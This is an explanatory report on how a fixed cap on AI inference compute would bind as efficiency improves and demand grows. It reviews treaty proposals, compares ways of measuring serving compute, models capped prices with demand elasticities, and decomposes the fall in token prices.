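# Falling cost per token and rising demand under a fixed cap on AI inference compute

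## What a cap on AI serving compute would limit

A chatbot or other AI system uses computation at two stages. Training builds the model by adjusting billions of numbers in a neural network until it does well at a set task. Inference, or serving, runs the finished model to answer people's requests. A serving cap limits the total computation that may be used for inference, worldwide or in one country. No worldwide serving cap is in force. The idea is part of a broader set of proposals for international agreements that would slow or stop the development of very powerful AI by limiting computation.

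A fixed cap on AI serving compute would constrain people more each year if use grows faster than efficiency, and less if efficiency grows faster. Both keep growing. Better chips and algorithms produce more answers from a fixed amount of computation, while use rises because answers get cheaper and models improve. The effect also depends partly on what the cap counts, and proposals differ on this much more than the common phrase "compute cap" would suggest.

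### Tokens, operations and chips

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each often a piece of a word. It reads the request, then writes its reply one token at a time. Processing each token requires computation with the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Providers count tokens because they bill for them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the documentation of four large providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock) and found that all of them meter tokens for each request. Their records separate out reasoning tokens, the working that a model writes before its final answer, and cached tokens, for which the provider has kept the results of earlier processing. A headline total counts cached and fresh tokens equally, although cached tokens take much less computation.

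Computers generate tokens by doing arithmetic. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication in the number format these computers use. FLOP counts these operations, and FLOP/s measures how many a machine performs per second, much as kilowatt-hours measure an amount of electricity and kilowatts the rate of using it. A machine that runs at 10²⁰ FLOP/s (a 1 followed by twenty zeros) for one day performs about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some proposals limit the total number of operations and others limit the rate, and the two are easy to confuse.

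Most AI serving runs on specialised chips, which are compared using Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, as the standard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. A newer chip can count as two or more H100-equivalents, and the ratio depends on the number format used.

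The research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks the AI industry, has the most detailed public estimate of how many of these chips exist. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Some of those chips were not yet running. Assuming one quarter of a year between sale and operation, about 16 million were running; assuming two quarters, about 12 million. At a peak rate of 990 trillion FLOP/s per H100-equivalent, the shorter lag gives a total of 1.6 × 10²² FLOP/s and the longer lag gives 1.2 × 10²². These totals go out of date quickly, since Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025 and expected similar growth in 2026.

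Besides answering questions, the chips in that stock train new models, run research experiments and choose the posts in social media feeds. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta) together had access to less than half of the stock. So 1.6 × 10²² FLOP/s is an upper bound on the compute the world could have used for serving at that date, and the actual amount was lower by an unknown margin.

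### What the proposals limit

The compute rules that governments have written so far concern training. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Ansari, neither covers inference, and nor does the UK's emerging voluntary code. This omission has become harder to defend because developers can now make a model more capable at inference, by having it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more compute at inference.

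Most international proposals also focus on training, including some whose titles suggest otherwise. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty whose main provision bans developing AI systems above a threshold of computation. The ban does not limit how much anyone may run systems below the threshold.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, goes further and asks for hard caps "both for training and for operation". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published it. Its eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*, would allow at most 10²⁷ FLOP in total to go into any AI output, and would let no system produce output at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Governments could adjust both starting values. Developers would have to report on models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.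 By the chapter's conversion, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s corresponds to about 1,000 H100s doing inference.

The speed limit is meant to stop a single AI system from working so fast that people lose control of it. It does little to limit the total volume of AI use, though its effect depends on what counts as one system. The chapter refers to a system "of connected neural networks and other software". On a natural reading, two copies of a model that answer unrelated requests and exchange no data are two systems, each with its own allowance, so a company could serve any number of customers by starting more copies. A stricter reading would count everything one company runs as one system. The limit would then cap each company's use but not the world's, because each additional company would have its own allowance.

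"Metered inference", a tool in the same chapter, is closer to a serving cap. A governor (by default the firm that sells the chips) would license a user to perform a set amount of inference, measured in hours, FLOP or tokens, after which the user would need new permission. Together, all the licences in a country would amount to a national serving cap. *Keep the Future Human* instead proposes the tool as a way to switch a model off by withholding the next licence, and sets no limit on the total.

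The example agreement by Scher and colleagues, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would by contrast restrict training and let people go on using existing models. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, and would put runs from 10²² FLOP upwards under supervision. They describe this as an attempt to "preserve economically valuable inference on existing AI models". They argue that controls on inference would be more invasive than controls on training, and they judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. But they also write that once a model could cause a catastrophe through inference, or automate a good part of AI research, an agreement would have to control both training and inference.

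The agreement's chip rules would affect serving indirectly. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility, and operators would have to power down chips whose use inspectors could not verify. The technical body could also restrict how fast chips run, to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training. Most important for serving, the governing council could limit the number of AI chips made worldwide each year to a level that would "allow replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications". If the council used that power, the world's stock of AI chips would nearly stop growing, and serving would have to run on that stock.

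Another article of the agreement restricts research on more efficient chips and better algorithms, including those for inference. Efficiency gains would let a fixed stock of chips do more work, so the agreement would hold back both the growth of the stock and the usual way to compensate for a lack of growth. A cap on serving alone would not restrict research in this way. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), a conference version published that July under the same title, still emphasizes the scale of training.

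*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, none of which gives a figure for total serving compute. Four concentrate on verification and set no threshold. The other four all limit training, and two of them also put a hard limit on processing speed. Aguirre's essay sets that limit at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and a 2025 plan called *A Narrow Path* sets it at 10¹⁹. The lower figure equals about 10,000 H100s, far too few to be a worldwide total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals in general as still "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage", so anyone studying a serving cap has to supply the number.

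### Operations, chips or speed

A rule could count serving compute in three ways. To compare them, suppose a provider owns 1,000 H100-equivalents, runs them at half their peak on average over the year, and divides them among ten copies of a model.

- An executed-operations cap counts the FLOP that the chips actually perform, here about 1.6 × 10²⁵ in the year.
- An installed-capacity cap counts the peak rate of the chips, busy or idle, here about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.
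- A per-system rate limit applies to each copy by itself, here about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The provider could add an eleventh copy, or a thousandth, and come no nearer to the limit.

Only the executed-operations cap and the installed-capacity cap restrict the total, and they create different incentives. A provider could produce more answers by keeping its chips busier under an installed-capacity cap, but not under an executed-operations cap.

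They also differ in what an inspector would have to measure. Counting executed operations requires a trustworthy meter on the chip, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that do not yet exist at the standard a treaty would need. Inspectors might use token records instead. Providers already keep these, and all four in Ansari's survey also limit how fast each customer can send requests. But the records are the provider's own, and none of the four reports energy use per request, which might have helped an inspector check them. The inspector would also need to know how many operations each model uses per token. Ansari rates none of his twenty monitoring and enforcement mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

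Chips are easier to count than operations because few firms make them and each one is a physical object with an owner, but the count is still incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's data trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a named company. They expect further work to reduce the remainder, perhaps to something on the order of a million. Satellites detect facilities above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents fairly reliably and smaller ones poorly. An error of a million chips out of 20 million would matter a great deal for detecting a secret training run. For a cap on everyday serving, that error of about 5 percent is small compared with the uncertainty over how many chips are switched on.

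A cap on installed serving capacity has a different weakness. The same chips can be used for serving and training, so an inspector has to tell the two apart. Scher and colleagues point out that training, with 2025 methods, needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so slow cables would restrict a cluster to serving. The distinction is less clear in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many attempts and then learns from the ones that score well. Generating the attempts is technically inference, but Scher and colleagues' agreement classes the whole process as training. A serving cap would need a similar rule, or developers could relabel their work to fit whichever limit had room.

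A cap, whatever it measures, has an effect only if it is binding, meaning that it is below the amount of computation users would buy without it. An installed-capacity cap equal to the stock running at the end of 2025 would not restrict any existing use on its first day. But if the industry would otherwise triple its stock within the year, as it did the year before, then by the end of that year the cap would block two thirds of the chips firms wanted to run. A per-system limit could restrict one company with an unusually large system just as severely without changing total use.

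### From operations to tokens

To compare any of these limits with actual use, one has to turn operations into tokens. Take a model with 32 billion active parameters. The word "active" matters because many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP:

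2 × 32 billion = 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token

The sum leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates the current token to earlier ones and whose cost grows with the length of the text. A system at the limit in Keep the Future Human could then produce, at full use of its chips,

10²⁰ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.6 billion tokens per second.

Google reports that its own services process about 1.2 billion tokens a second. The limit Aguirre designed for one system is on the scale of the traffic of one of the world's largest AI providers. The comparison is loose, since Google runs models of many sizes and no provider gets the full peak rate out of its chips.

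The table below applies the same conversion to a range of sizes. Each token figure is an upper bound, based on chips running at full capacity and serving only this model.

| What runs | H100-equivalents | Peak FLOP/s | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 1 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 15,000 |
| Largest unmonitored cluster in Scher and colleagues | 16 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 250,000 |
| Speed limit in *A Narrow Path* | 10,000 | 10¹⁹ | 160 million |
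| Speed limit in Keep the Future Human | 100,000 | 10²⁰ | 1.6 billion |
| OpenAI at the end of 2025, per Epoch AI | 1.7 million | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 26 billion |
| World at the end of 2025, per Epoch AI | 16 million | 1.6 × 10²² | 250 billion |

The world's working chips at the end of 2025 could have powered about 160 systems at the 10²⁰ limit, and OpenAI's share alone could have powered about 17. A cap of 10²⁰ on all serving worldwide, rather than on each system, would have shut down more than 99 percent of the stock. Assuming the longer installation lag, which reduces the stock to 12 million, the chips could have powered about 120 systems, and the global cap would still have shut down more than 99 percent of them.

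A cap on executed operations would naturally be set in FLOP, and over a full year the world's stock could have performed at most about 5 × 10²⁹. That is some 30 tokens a second for each of the world's 8 billion people. This ceiling is less generous than it sounds, because it assumes a fairly small model, with 32 billion active parameters, and counts tokens rather than the finished work people want. Under the same caps, a model with 320 billion active parameters would cut every figure in the last column to a tenth, and one with 3.2 billion would multiply them by ten.

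## When a fixed cap loosens and when it tightens

A small model, which adds a cap to the textbook demand curve with constant elasticity, shows how efficiency gains and demand growth combine over time. The calculation is original to this report and nobody has fitted it to a real serving cap, so its numbers are only illustrative.

### Demand with and without a cap

The model counts tasks. A task is one finished piece of work at a given quality, say an answered question or a repaired program. Users want

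tasks demanded = A × p^(−ε)

Here p is the price per task and A is the scale of demand. The elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which the number of tasks rises when the price falls by one percent. With the price unchanged, A grows when more people adopt AI, when models improve or when someone finds a new use for them. Economists call this growth a demand shift. Total AI use reflects both the demand shift and the response to falling prices, so we can't tell from a chart of total use how large either one is.

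The cost of a task depends on c, the dollars per operation, and on o, the operations per task. If competition keeps the price equal to cost, then p = c × o. Multiplying the number of tasks by o gives the computation users would buy if there were no cap:

desired operations = A × c^(−ε) × o^(1−ε)

A lower cost per operation, c, always raises the total computation demanded, because tasks become cheaper and people ask for more of them, while each task takes as many operations as before. A more efficient model, with fewer operations per task, o, uses less computation on each task, but the lower price also leads people to ask for more tasks. Total computation therefore falls if the price elasticity of demand, ε, is below 1, stays the same if ε is exactly 1, and rises if ε is above 1.

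*The Rebound Effect* (Dimitropoulos and Sorrell, 2006) gives the same rule for energy: the elasticity of energy use with respect to efficiency equals the elasticity of demand for the service, minus one. If the elasticity of driving is 0.1, then cars that are 10 percent more efficient reduce fuel use by about 9 percent, because extra driving offsets a tenth of the saving. This offset is called the rebound. When the elasticity exceeds 1, the extra use exceeds the saving, which the energy literature calls backfire and most writers on AI call the Jevons paradox.

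*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, a 2026 paper that models the AI industry, expresses the threshold in terms of total spending on AI services, which rises as the price falls if and only if the elasticity is above 1. But when chips get cheaper, spending can fall while computation rises. With ε = 0.8, a 1.4-fold fall in c reduces spending by about 7 percent and raises the number of operations by 31 percent.

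Now add an executed-operations cap, K, that is below the desired amount. Providers can complete K ÷ o tasks. The price rises until users want exactly that many:

price per task under the cap = (A × o ÷ K)^(1/ε)

value of one operation = price per task ÷ o

The cost of performing an operation, c, does not appear in the first of these formulas. Once the cap binds, cheaper hardware does not help users, because it does not let providers finish any more tasks. The saving goes to permit holders. A permit is worth the value of an operation minus c, so its price rises by as much as c falls.

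If desired operations are below K, the permit is worth nothing and the price returns to c × o. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) models a smaller case with the same structure, in which a provider divides a fixed fleet of chips among several AI models. The fleet's scarcity price is positive only when the fleet cannot handle all the work that would be profitable at a scarcity price of zero.

### Three meanings of "tighter"

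A cap can be tighter than last year in three ways. It can block more computation, and so prevent more activity. Tasks can cost users more, which is the change users notice. Permits can cost providers more, which matters for enforcement because the permit price is roughly what a provider could earn by performing one operation more than the rules allow.

These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the cap only just binds at the start, so K equals desired operations and the permit price is zero. Over the next year, o falls to a third of its starting value and c falls by a factor of 1.4. The table gives the results for two elasticities and two rates of growth in A. Every figure is a multiple of its starting value, except the permit price, which is a multiple of the initial cost of an operation.

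| After one year | A doubles, ε = 1.2 | A doubles, ε = 0.8 | A rises tenfold, ε = 1.2 | A rises tenfold, ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired operations without a cap | 3.7 | 2.1 | 18.7 | 10.5 |
| Tasks completed under the cap | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Price per task under the cap | 0.71 | 0.60 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Value of one operation | 2.1 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 13.5 |
| Permit price | 1.4 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 12.8 |

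When A doubles and ε is 1.2, users pay 29 percent less per task than they did a year earlier. At the old price they would want twice as many tasks, but the cap now has room for three times as many, so providers have to lower the price to sell the rest. To a regulator, however, the cap looks much tighter, because users would buy 3.7 times the computation it allows and the value of an operation has more than doubled.

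If the same changes recur for five years, the gap between the measures becomes very large. The cap then supports 243 times as many tasks as at the start, at 18 percent of the original price. Desired operations are about 720 times the cap, and the value of an operation has risen 45-fold. Users are better off than at the start but far worse off than they would be without a cap, when a task would cost about 240 times less. It is fair to say either that the cap has loosened or that it has tightened, as long as the quantity being measured is stated.

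The price per task falls whenever A grows by less than the factor by which o shrinks (here threefold), whatever the value of ε. Backfire therefore matters less to users under a binding cap than the debate about the Jevons paradox suggests. With an elasticity of 1.2, more efficient models would raise total computation in an open market, but under the cap they still lower the price per task. Users pay more per task when demand shifts up by a larger factor than operations per task fall, as in the tenfold columns.

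Elasticity does determine how far the price moves. When A rises tenfold, the price rises 2.7-fold if elasticity is 1.2 and 4.5-fold if it is 0.8. At 0.4 it would rise about twentyfold. When users are reluctant to give up tasks, the price has to rise further before enough of them do. The same reluctance makes the price fall further when the cap has room to spare, which is why it falls to 0.60 with an elasticity of 0.8 but only to 0.71 with an elasticity of 1.2.

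A fall in o makes each operation more valuable if ε is above 1 and less valuable if ε is below 1. If ε is 0.8 and o falls to a third of its level over a year, the value of an operation still rises if A grows by more than about 25 percent in that year. So if A grows by a factor of between 1.25 and 3, users pay less per task even though each operation becomes more valuable.

A fixed cap could also stop binding. With ε = 0.8 and the same efficiency gains, this would require A to shrink by about 5 percent a year. With ε = 0.3, doubling A would raise desired operations by only 3 percent. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell give 0.3 to 0.4 as the typical long-run range for energy. If demand for AI were as unresponsive as demand for energy, a fixed cap would be much less restrictive than most people who discuss AI assume.

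### If the elasticity does not stay constant

A constant elasticity is a strong assumption because it rules out saturation of demand. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell expect rebound to shrink as consumption rises. Households with better heating turn it up, but few want their rooms much above 22 °C. If AI use worked like heating, ε would approach zero as tasks became cheap, and further gains in efficiency would reduce desired operations almost one for one.

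*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) takes the opposite view of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. It argues that demand has no natural saturation point as long as more computation improves performance. That inference needs more support, because users will pay for longer reasoning only while the improvement is worth its cost, and a slightly better answer to an easy question is worth very little. The argument is more convincing for research and programming, where there are always harder problems to solve.

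*AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for trading contracts on the price of tokens, adds that a growing share of demand will come from uses that need continuous inference, such as autonomous driving, industrial robots and medical diagnosis. These uses would hardly cut back if inference became more expensive, so the overall price elasticity of demand should fall and supply shocks should move prices more. This prediction is based on an analogy with electricity, not on measurements. If it is right, a cap that raises prices only moderately in its early years could raise them sharply later, after a demand shift of the same size.

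The elasticity that matters under a cap is also hard to observe. Market data come from a period of falling prices, so they show how people respond when AI gets cheaper. A cap that binds hard would hold prices far above any in those data, at levels where only the most valuable uses remain. Energy demand gives a reason for caution in extrapolating from those data. According to Dimitropoulos and Sorrell, estimated elasticities are larger when prices rise than when they fall, because people who bought insulation during a price spike keep it afterwards. The estimates are also larger in the long run than in the short run.

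These effects are not specific to AI. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, found that models of the whole economy can produce almost any rebound, depending on the form of their equations. One well-known growth model yields backfire because it lets energy substitute easily for other inputs. If it required fixed proportions, it would yield no rebound. The constant-elasticity curve used here has the same weakness, because the choice of ε determines whether backfire occurs. The condition on the price per task holds whatever the shape of the curve. The capped price falls when A × o falls, as long as users want fewer tasks at higher prices and A scales demand by the same factor at every price.

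### If price differs from cost

Competition may fail to keep the price at cost. A constant markup would matter little to the model, because it lowers the level of desired operations without changing their growth. Concentrated ownership of permits is a bigger problem. If one company held all the permits and ε were below 1, it would always earn more by selling fewer tasks at a higher price, so it would leave permits unused and users would face a tighter cap than the law had set. With ε = 1.2, it would also leave permits unused at first, until the capped price had risen to six times the cost of a task, which is the ordinary monopoly price at that elasticity.

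Providers can also ration compute without raising prices. In mid-2025, when export controls had left Chinese AI companies short of chips, users faced slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, publicly acknowledged complaints that its new model Kimi K2 was very slow. Where providers ration this way, compute goes to whoever is willing to wait instead of whoever values it most. The posted price doesn't reflect the scarcity, so a regulator who watched only prices would wrongly conclude that the cap was loose.

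Computing is only part of the cost of a finished task. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), on the use of AI to evaluate work inside organisations, argues that rebound depends on the total cost of a usable result, including integrating the system and checking its output. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds liability for mistakes, which grows with the value of the transaction and does not fall as chips get cheaper.

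These other costs weaken the response to cheaper computing. If computing makes up a fifth of the full cost of a task, and the elasticity with respect to full cost is 1.5, then a one percent fall in the computing cost raises the number of tasks by only about 0.3 percent. Total operations would then fall when o falls, even though an elasticity of 1.5 seems to imply backfire. Under a cap, the other costs also make permits more expensive, because the price of computing has to rise a lot before the full cost rises enough to deter users. This effect is limited because computing becomes a larger share of the full cost as its price rises, which makes users more responsive to further increases.

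### If tasks differ

The model treats all tasks as alike, which is false. Inference prices vary widely, and averages can hide much of that variation. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of AI inference prices, lists $0.15 per million tokens for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and $15 for Claude Opus, a large one from Anthropic.

Under a binding cap, different tasks compete for the same operations. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) shows that a provider with limited resources should serve a request only if what it brings in exceeds the scarcity price of the resources it uses. With a single cap on operations, this means ranking tasks by value per operation. A search of legal documents that saves a lawyer an hour may rank higher than a chatbot joke even if it uses thousands of times more computation.

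Competition between tasks also qualifies the finding that efficiency helps users whatever the elasticity. Suppose two kinds of task each use half of the capped operations, and only one becomes three times as efficient. If both have an elasticity of 1.2, demand for the improved task grows so much that it draws operations away from the other. The improved task's price falls to 0.37 of its old level, and the other task's price rises by 10 percent. With an elasticity of 0.8, the improved task frees operations instead, and the other becomes 12 percent cheaper. So backfire does matter under a cap, because it raises prices for people whose own tasks have not become more efficient. For example, students could pay more for tutoring software if programmers' tools improve faster.

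Operations per task (o) may also depend on the price of tokens. *The Headless Firm* argues that as tokens get cheaper, demand for deeper reasoning rises, because developers let models take more steps to check and refine their work. A binding cap would instead lead users to choose shorter reasoning or a smaller model, so the cap would support more tasks at somewhat lower quality. This would help users cope with scarcity, but a shallower answer is a different product, and counting the change as a fall in o would overstate how much more work the cap could support.

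### Efficiency that scarcity brings about

The analysis so far has assumed that the cap doesn't affect how fast o falls. But a binding cap makes each operation worth more than it costs to perform, which gives providers a stronger reason to find ways to use fewer operations. Economists call the resulting technical progress induced innovation, and its best-studied case is the oil shocks of the 1970s.

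In *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998) associated a quarter to a half of the improvement in new household appliances' energy efficiency over two decades with the rise in energy prices after 1973. A sizeable part of the rest seemed to have happened regardless. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp found from US patents between 1970 and 1994 that higher energy prices and a better stock of existing knowledge both led to more energy-saving inventions. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) estimated from data on the whole US economy that energy-saving progress sped up sharply when the oil shocks hit. They also estimated that firms could hardly replace energy with capital or labour in the short run but could replace a good deal of it in the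 long run.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers cut operations per task by a further 19 percent each time the value of an operation doubles (an elasticity of 0.3). In the example where A doubles and ε is 1.2, the price per task would then fall to 0.58 of its starting level instead of 0.71. Where A rises tenfold, the price would rise 1.6-fold instead of 2.7-fold. Induced efficiency of this size would weaken the cap's effect without eliminating it. The calculation also assumes that the whole response happens within one year, while the findings of Hassler and colleagues suggest a slower one.

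The reward for saving operations is another reason to doubt that AI would repeat the experience with oil. An improvement that removes one percent of the operations from every task is worth about one percent of the total bill for operations. Because energy demand is inelastic, the oil shocks raised the total energy bill and with it the reward for saving energy. A cap on AI raises the total bill only if ε is below 1. In the worked example with ε = 0.8, the bill after one year is 1.8 times its starting value under the cap and 1.5 times without it. With ε = 1.2, it is 2.1 times under the cap and 2.7 times without it. When demand is elastic, the cap makes each saved operation more valuable but reduces the number of operations so much that it lowers the total reward for saving them. The cap would still shift effort from cheaper chips towards models that need fewer operations per task, since only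 those models let a provider complete more tasks.

An efficiency improvement that a policy forces may also make the product more expensive or worse. Gillingham and colleagues distinguish this from a "zero-cost breakthrough", which improves efficiency and changes nothing else. Fullerton and Ta (2020) showed that a forced improvement can produce negative rebound, meaning that energy use falls by more than the efficiency gain alone would imply. Under a serving cap, engineers would spend time on savings that nobody would otherwise have thought worthwhile, and users would bear part of that cost.

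It is uncertain how much more compute developers could save. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the computation they needed to train a model to a given capability. Shared algorithmic progress had contributed a factor of 7.5. These figures concern training, and models that do not reason at length, so they do not transfer directly to serving, but they suggest that less efficient developers could gain a great deal by adopting methods that others already use. However, some of the best methods are proprietary, and a cap would give their owners another reason to keep them secret.

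*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that developers have to run experiments to find better algorithms, so a limit on compute may slow the progress that would have compensated for it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), however, found that several important advances help even at very small scale, including FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention. A cap on inference alone would leave experiments unrestricted, so this objection applies more strongly to agreements that limit all AI compute.

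China is the closest thing to a live test, because US export controls have made advanced chips scarce there for years. Mint credits "a relentless focus on efficiency" there with breakthroughs, and the developer DeepSeek has published techniques that some Western researchers have adopted. The shortage still persisted. Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips* quotes Justin Lin, who leads development of Alibaba's Qwen models, as saying in January 2026 that "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources". Later that year, Alibaba's chief executive warned that the company's computing deficit could worsen over the next two years.

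It is hard to know how much of the Chinese progress to credit to scarcity, since American companies with plenty of chips were also improving their efficiency. Chinese companies also had ways to respond besides economising. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* quotes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, that remote access supplied nearly a quarter of China's total computing power and smuggled chips a further fifth. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* describes a faster move to chips from domestic makers such as Huawei. A worldwide cap that counted every maker's chips would close the legal routes among these. Providers would then have more reason to economise than Chinese companies had, and fewer alternatives if their savings came too slowly.

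## Why tokens became cheaper and which causes stretch a cap

The price of a token can fall because the provider does less arithmetic to produce it, in which case a fixed number of operations yields more tokens. The price can also fall because chips became cheaper or because competition forced the provider to accept a smaller profit, but neither changes how much arithmetic a token needs. Price statistics mix these causes, so a fast fall in prices does not by itself mean that a capped amount of compute would produce more tokens.

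### How fast prices have fallen

Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could match a given score on one of six benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. In March 2023, matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored higher for $0.12. Based on the fitted trend, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold per year. For the other scores Epoch AI tracked, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The median of the 21 trends in its table, calculated from its fitted prices, is close to 50-fold.

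The fastest of these rates are the least reliable. The 900-fold figure is based on seven months of data, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to Phi 4 that December, during which the price fell about 60-fold. Nobody has seen a full year at that pace, and Epoch AI is unsure that the fastest declines will persist. Price per token also doesn't account for how many tokens a model writes, so a model that needs ten times as many tokens to reach the same score looks cheaper than it is.

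Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

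*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports much slower declines. Prices halved every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones, or fell 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. Flagship models showed no usable trend. Even in the two cheaper tiers, time explains only 19 and 31 percent of the variation in price. The tiers also depend partly on price. If an equally good model at a tenth of the price replaces a mid-priced one, it counts as an economy model, and the mid tier does not record the fall. The half-lives therefore measure price changes within each tier and provide little evidence of how the cost of a fixed capability changes.

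In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 posted prices to measure the whole market for text and code models, not just the cheapest ones. An index that tracked each model's own price fell only 7 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, because providers seldom reprice a model after launch. An index that held capability constant, as measured by a scale built from many benchmarks, fell about 40 percent a year. All of that decline came from better models arriving at similar prices, and the average posted price of the models on sale rose by about 7 percent a year.

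The 40 percent estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. When Zhu dropped six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the estimate fell to about 29 percent, with an interval that includes zero. An earlier version of the paper estimated a faster decline of about 52 percent, but its data included a final month whose prices came from a different source.

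| Study | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest token from a model with a given score | November 2021 to February 2025 | 9- to 900-fold, median near 50-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | List prices within a tier | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9-fold (economy), 1.6-fold (mid) |
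| Zhu | List prices of all models at equal capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

The different periods covered probably explain much of the gap between 50-fold and 1.7-fold. Epoch AI's series starts when GPT-3 and GPT-4 had almost no competitors, while Zhu's starts after most of the early price cuts. Method alone does not explain the gap, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, much as Epoch AI did, and found falls of only 37 to 57 percent a year, depending on the level.

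The decline in list prices seems to have paused in 2026. Zhu's index rose about 5 percent between January and July, which is too little to distinguish from no change. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that by August, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their token prices within six weeks. The best available model has kept getting more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark's record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because records tend to go to larger models that write more tokens.

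### Splitting the fall into causes

Gundlach and colleagues also give the most careful breakdown of the price decline. They isolated the algorithmic part, which they define as the reduction in operations needed for a given task, by removing the effects of two other causes.

They removed competition by looking only at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many firms can host such a model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running the chips. They then divided by the yearly fall in the cost of hardware. For GPQA Diamond the steps are:

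- All models on the price-performance frontier became 5.3 times cheaper a year.
- Open-weight models on that frontier became 4.6 times cheaper.
- Hardware accounts for a factor of 1.43, and 4.6 ÷ 1.43 leaves 3.2 for algorithms.

On a logarithmic scale, which makes the shares add up, algorithms account for 70 percent of the decline on these science questions, hardware for 21 percent and competition for 9 percent. On a mathematics benchmark, algorithms again account for a factor of about 3.3, but all models together became 11.7 times cheaper, so competition's share rises to 37 percent. The estimate for algorithms varies less between the two benchmarks than the estimate for competition, although its 90 percent interval for the science questions is wide, from 1.5 to 6.8.

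The hardware factor seems slightly wrong. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate whose title gives the improvement in performance per dollar as around 30 percent a year. That would make an operation 23 percent cheaper, a factor of 1.3, but they treat it as a 30 percent fall in cost, which gives 1.43. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses their estimate in a model of AI progress, gives the hardware factor as about 1.3. A more recent figure from Epoch AI is 1.49. The choice hardly matters, because the algorithmic factor is between 3.1 and 3.5 with any of these values.

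A more serious problem is that the remainder includes everything that made open models cheaper other than cheaper hardware. If a host keeps its chips busier, or switches to a number format that its chips process faster, the price falls and the method counts the drop as algorithmic progress, even though the model performs as many operations as before. The estimate of 3.2-fold a year is therefore more likely to overestimate the operations saved than to underestimate them.

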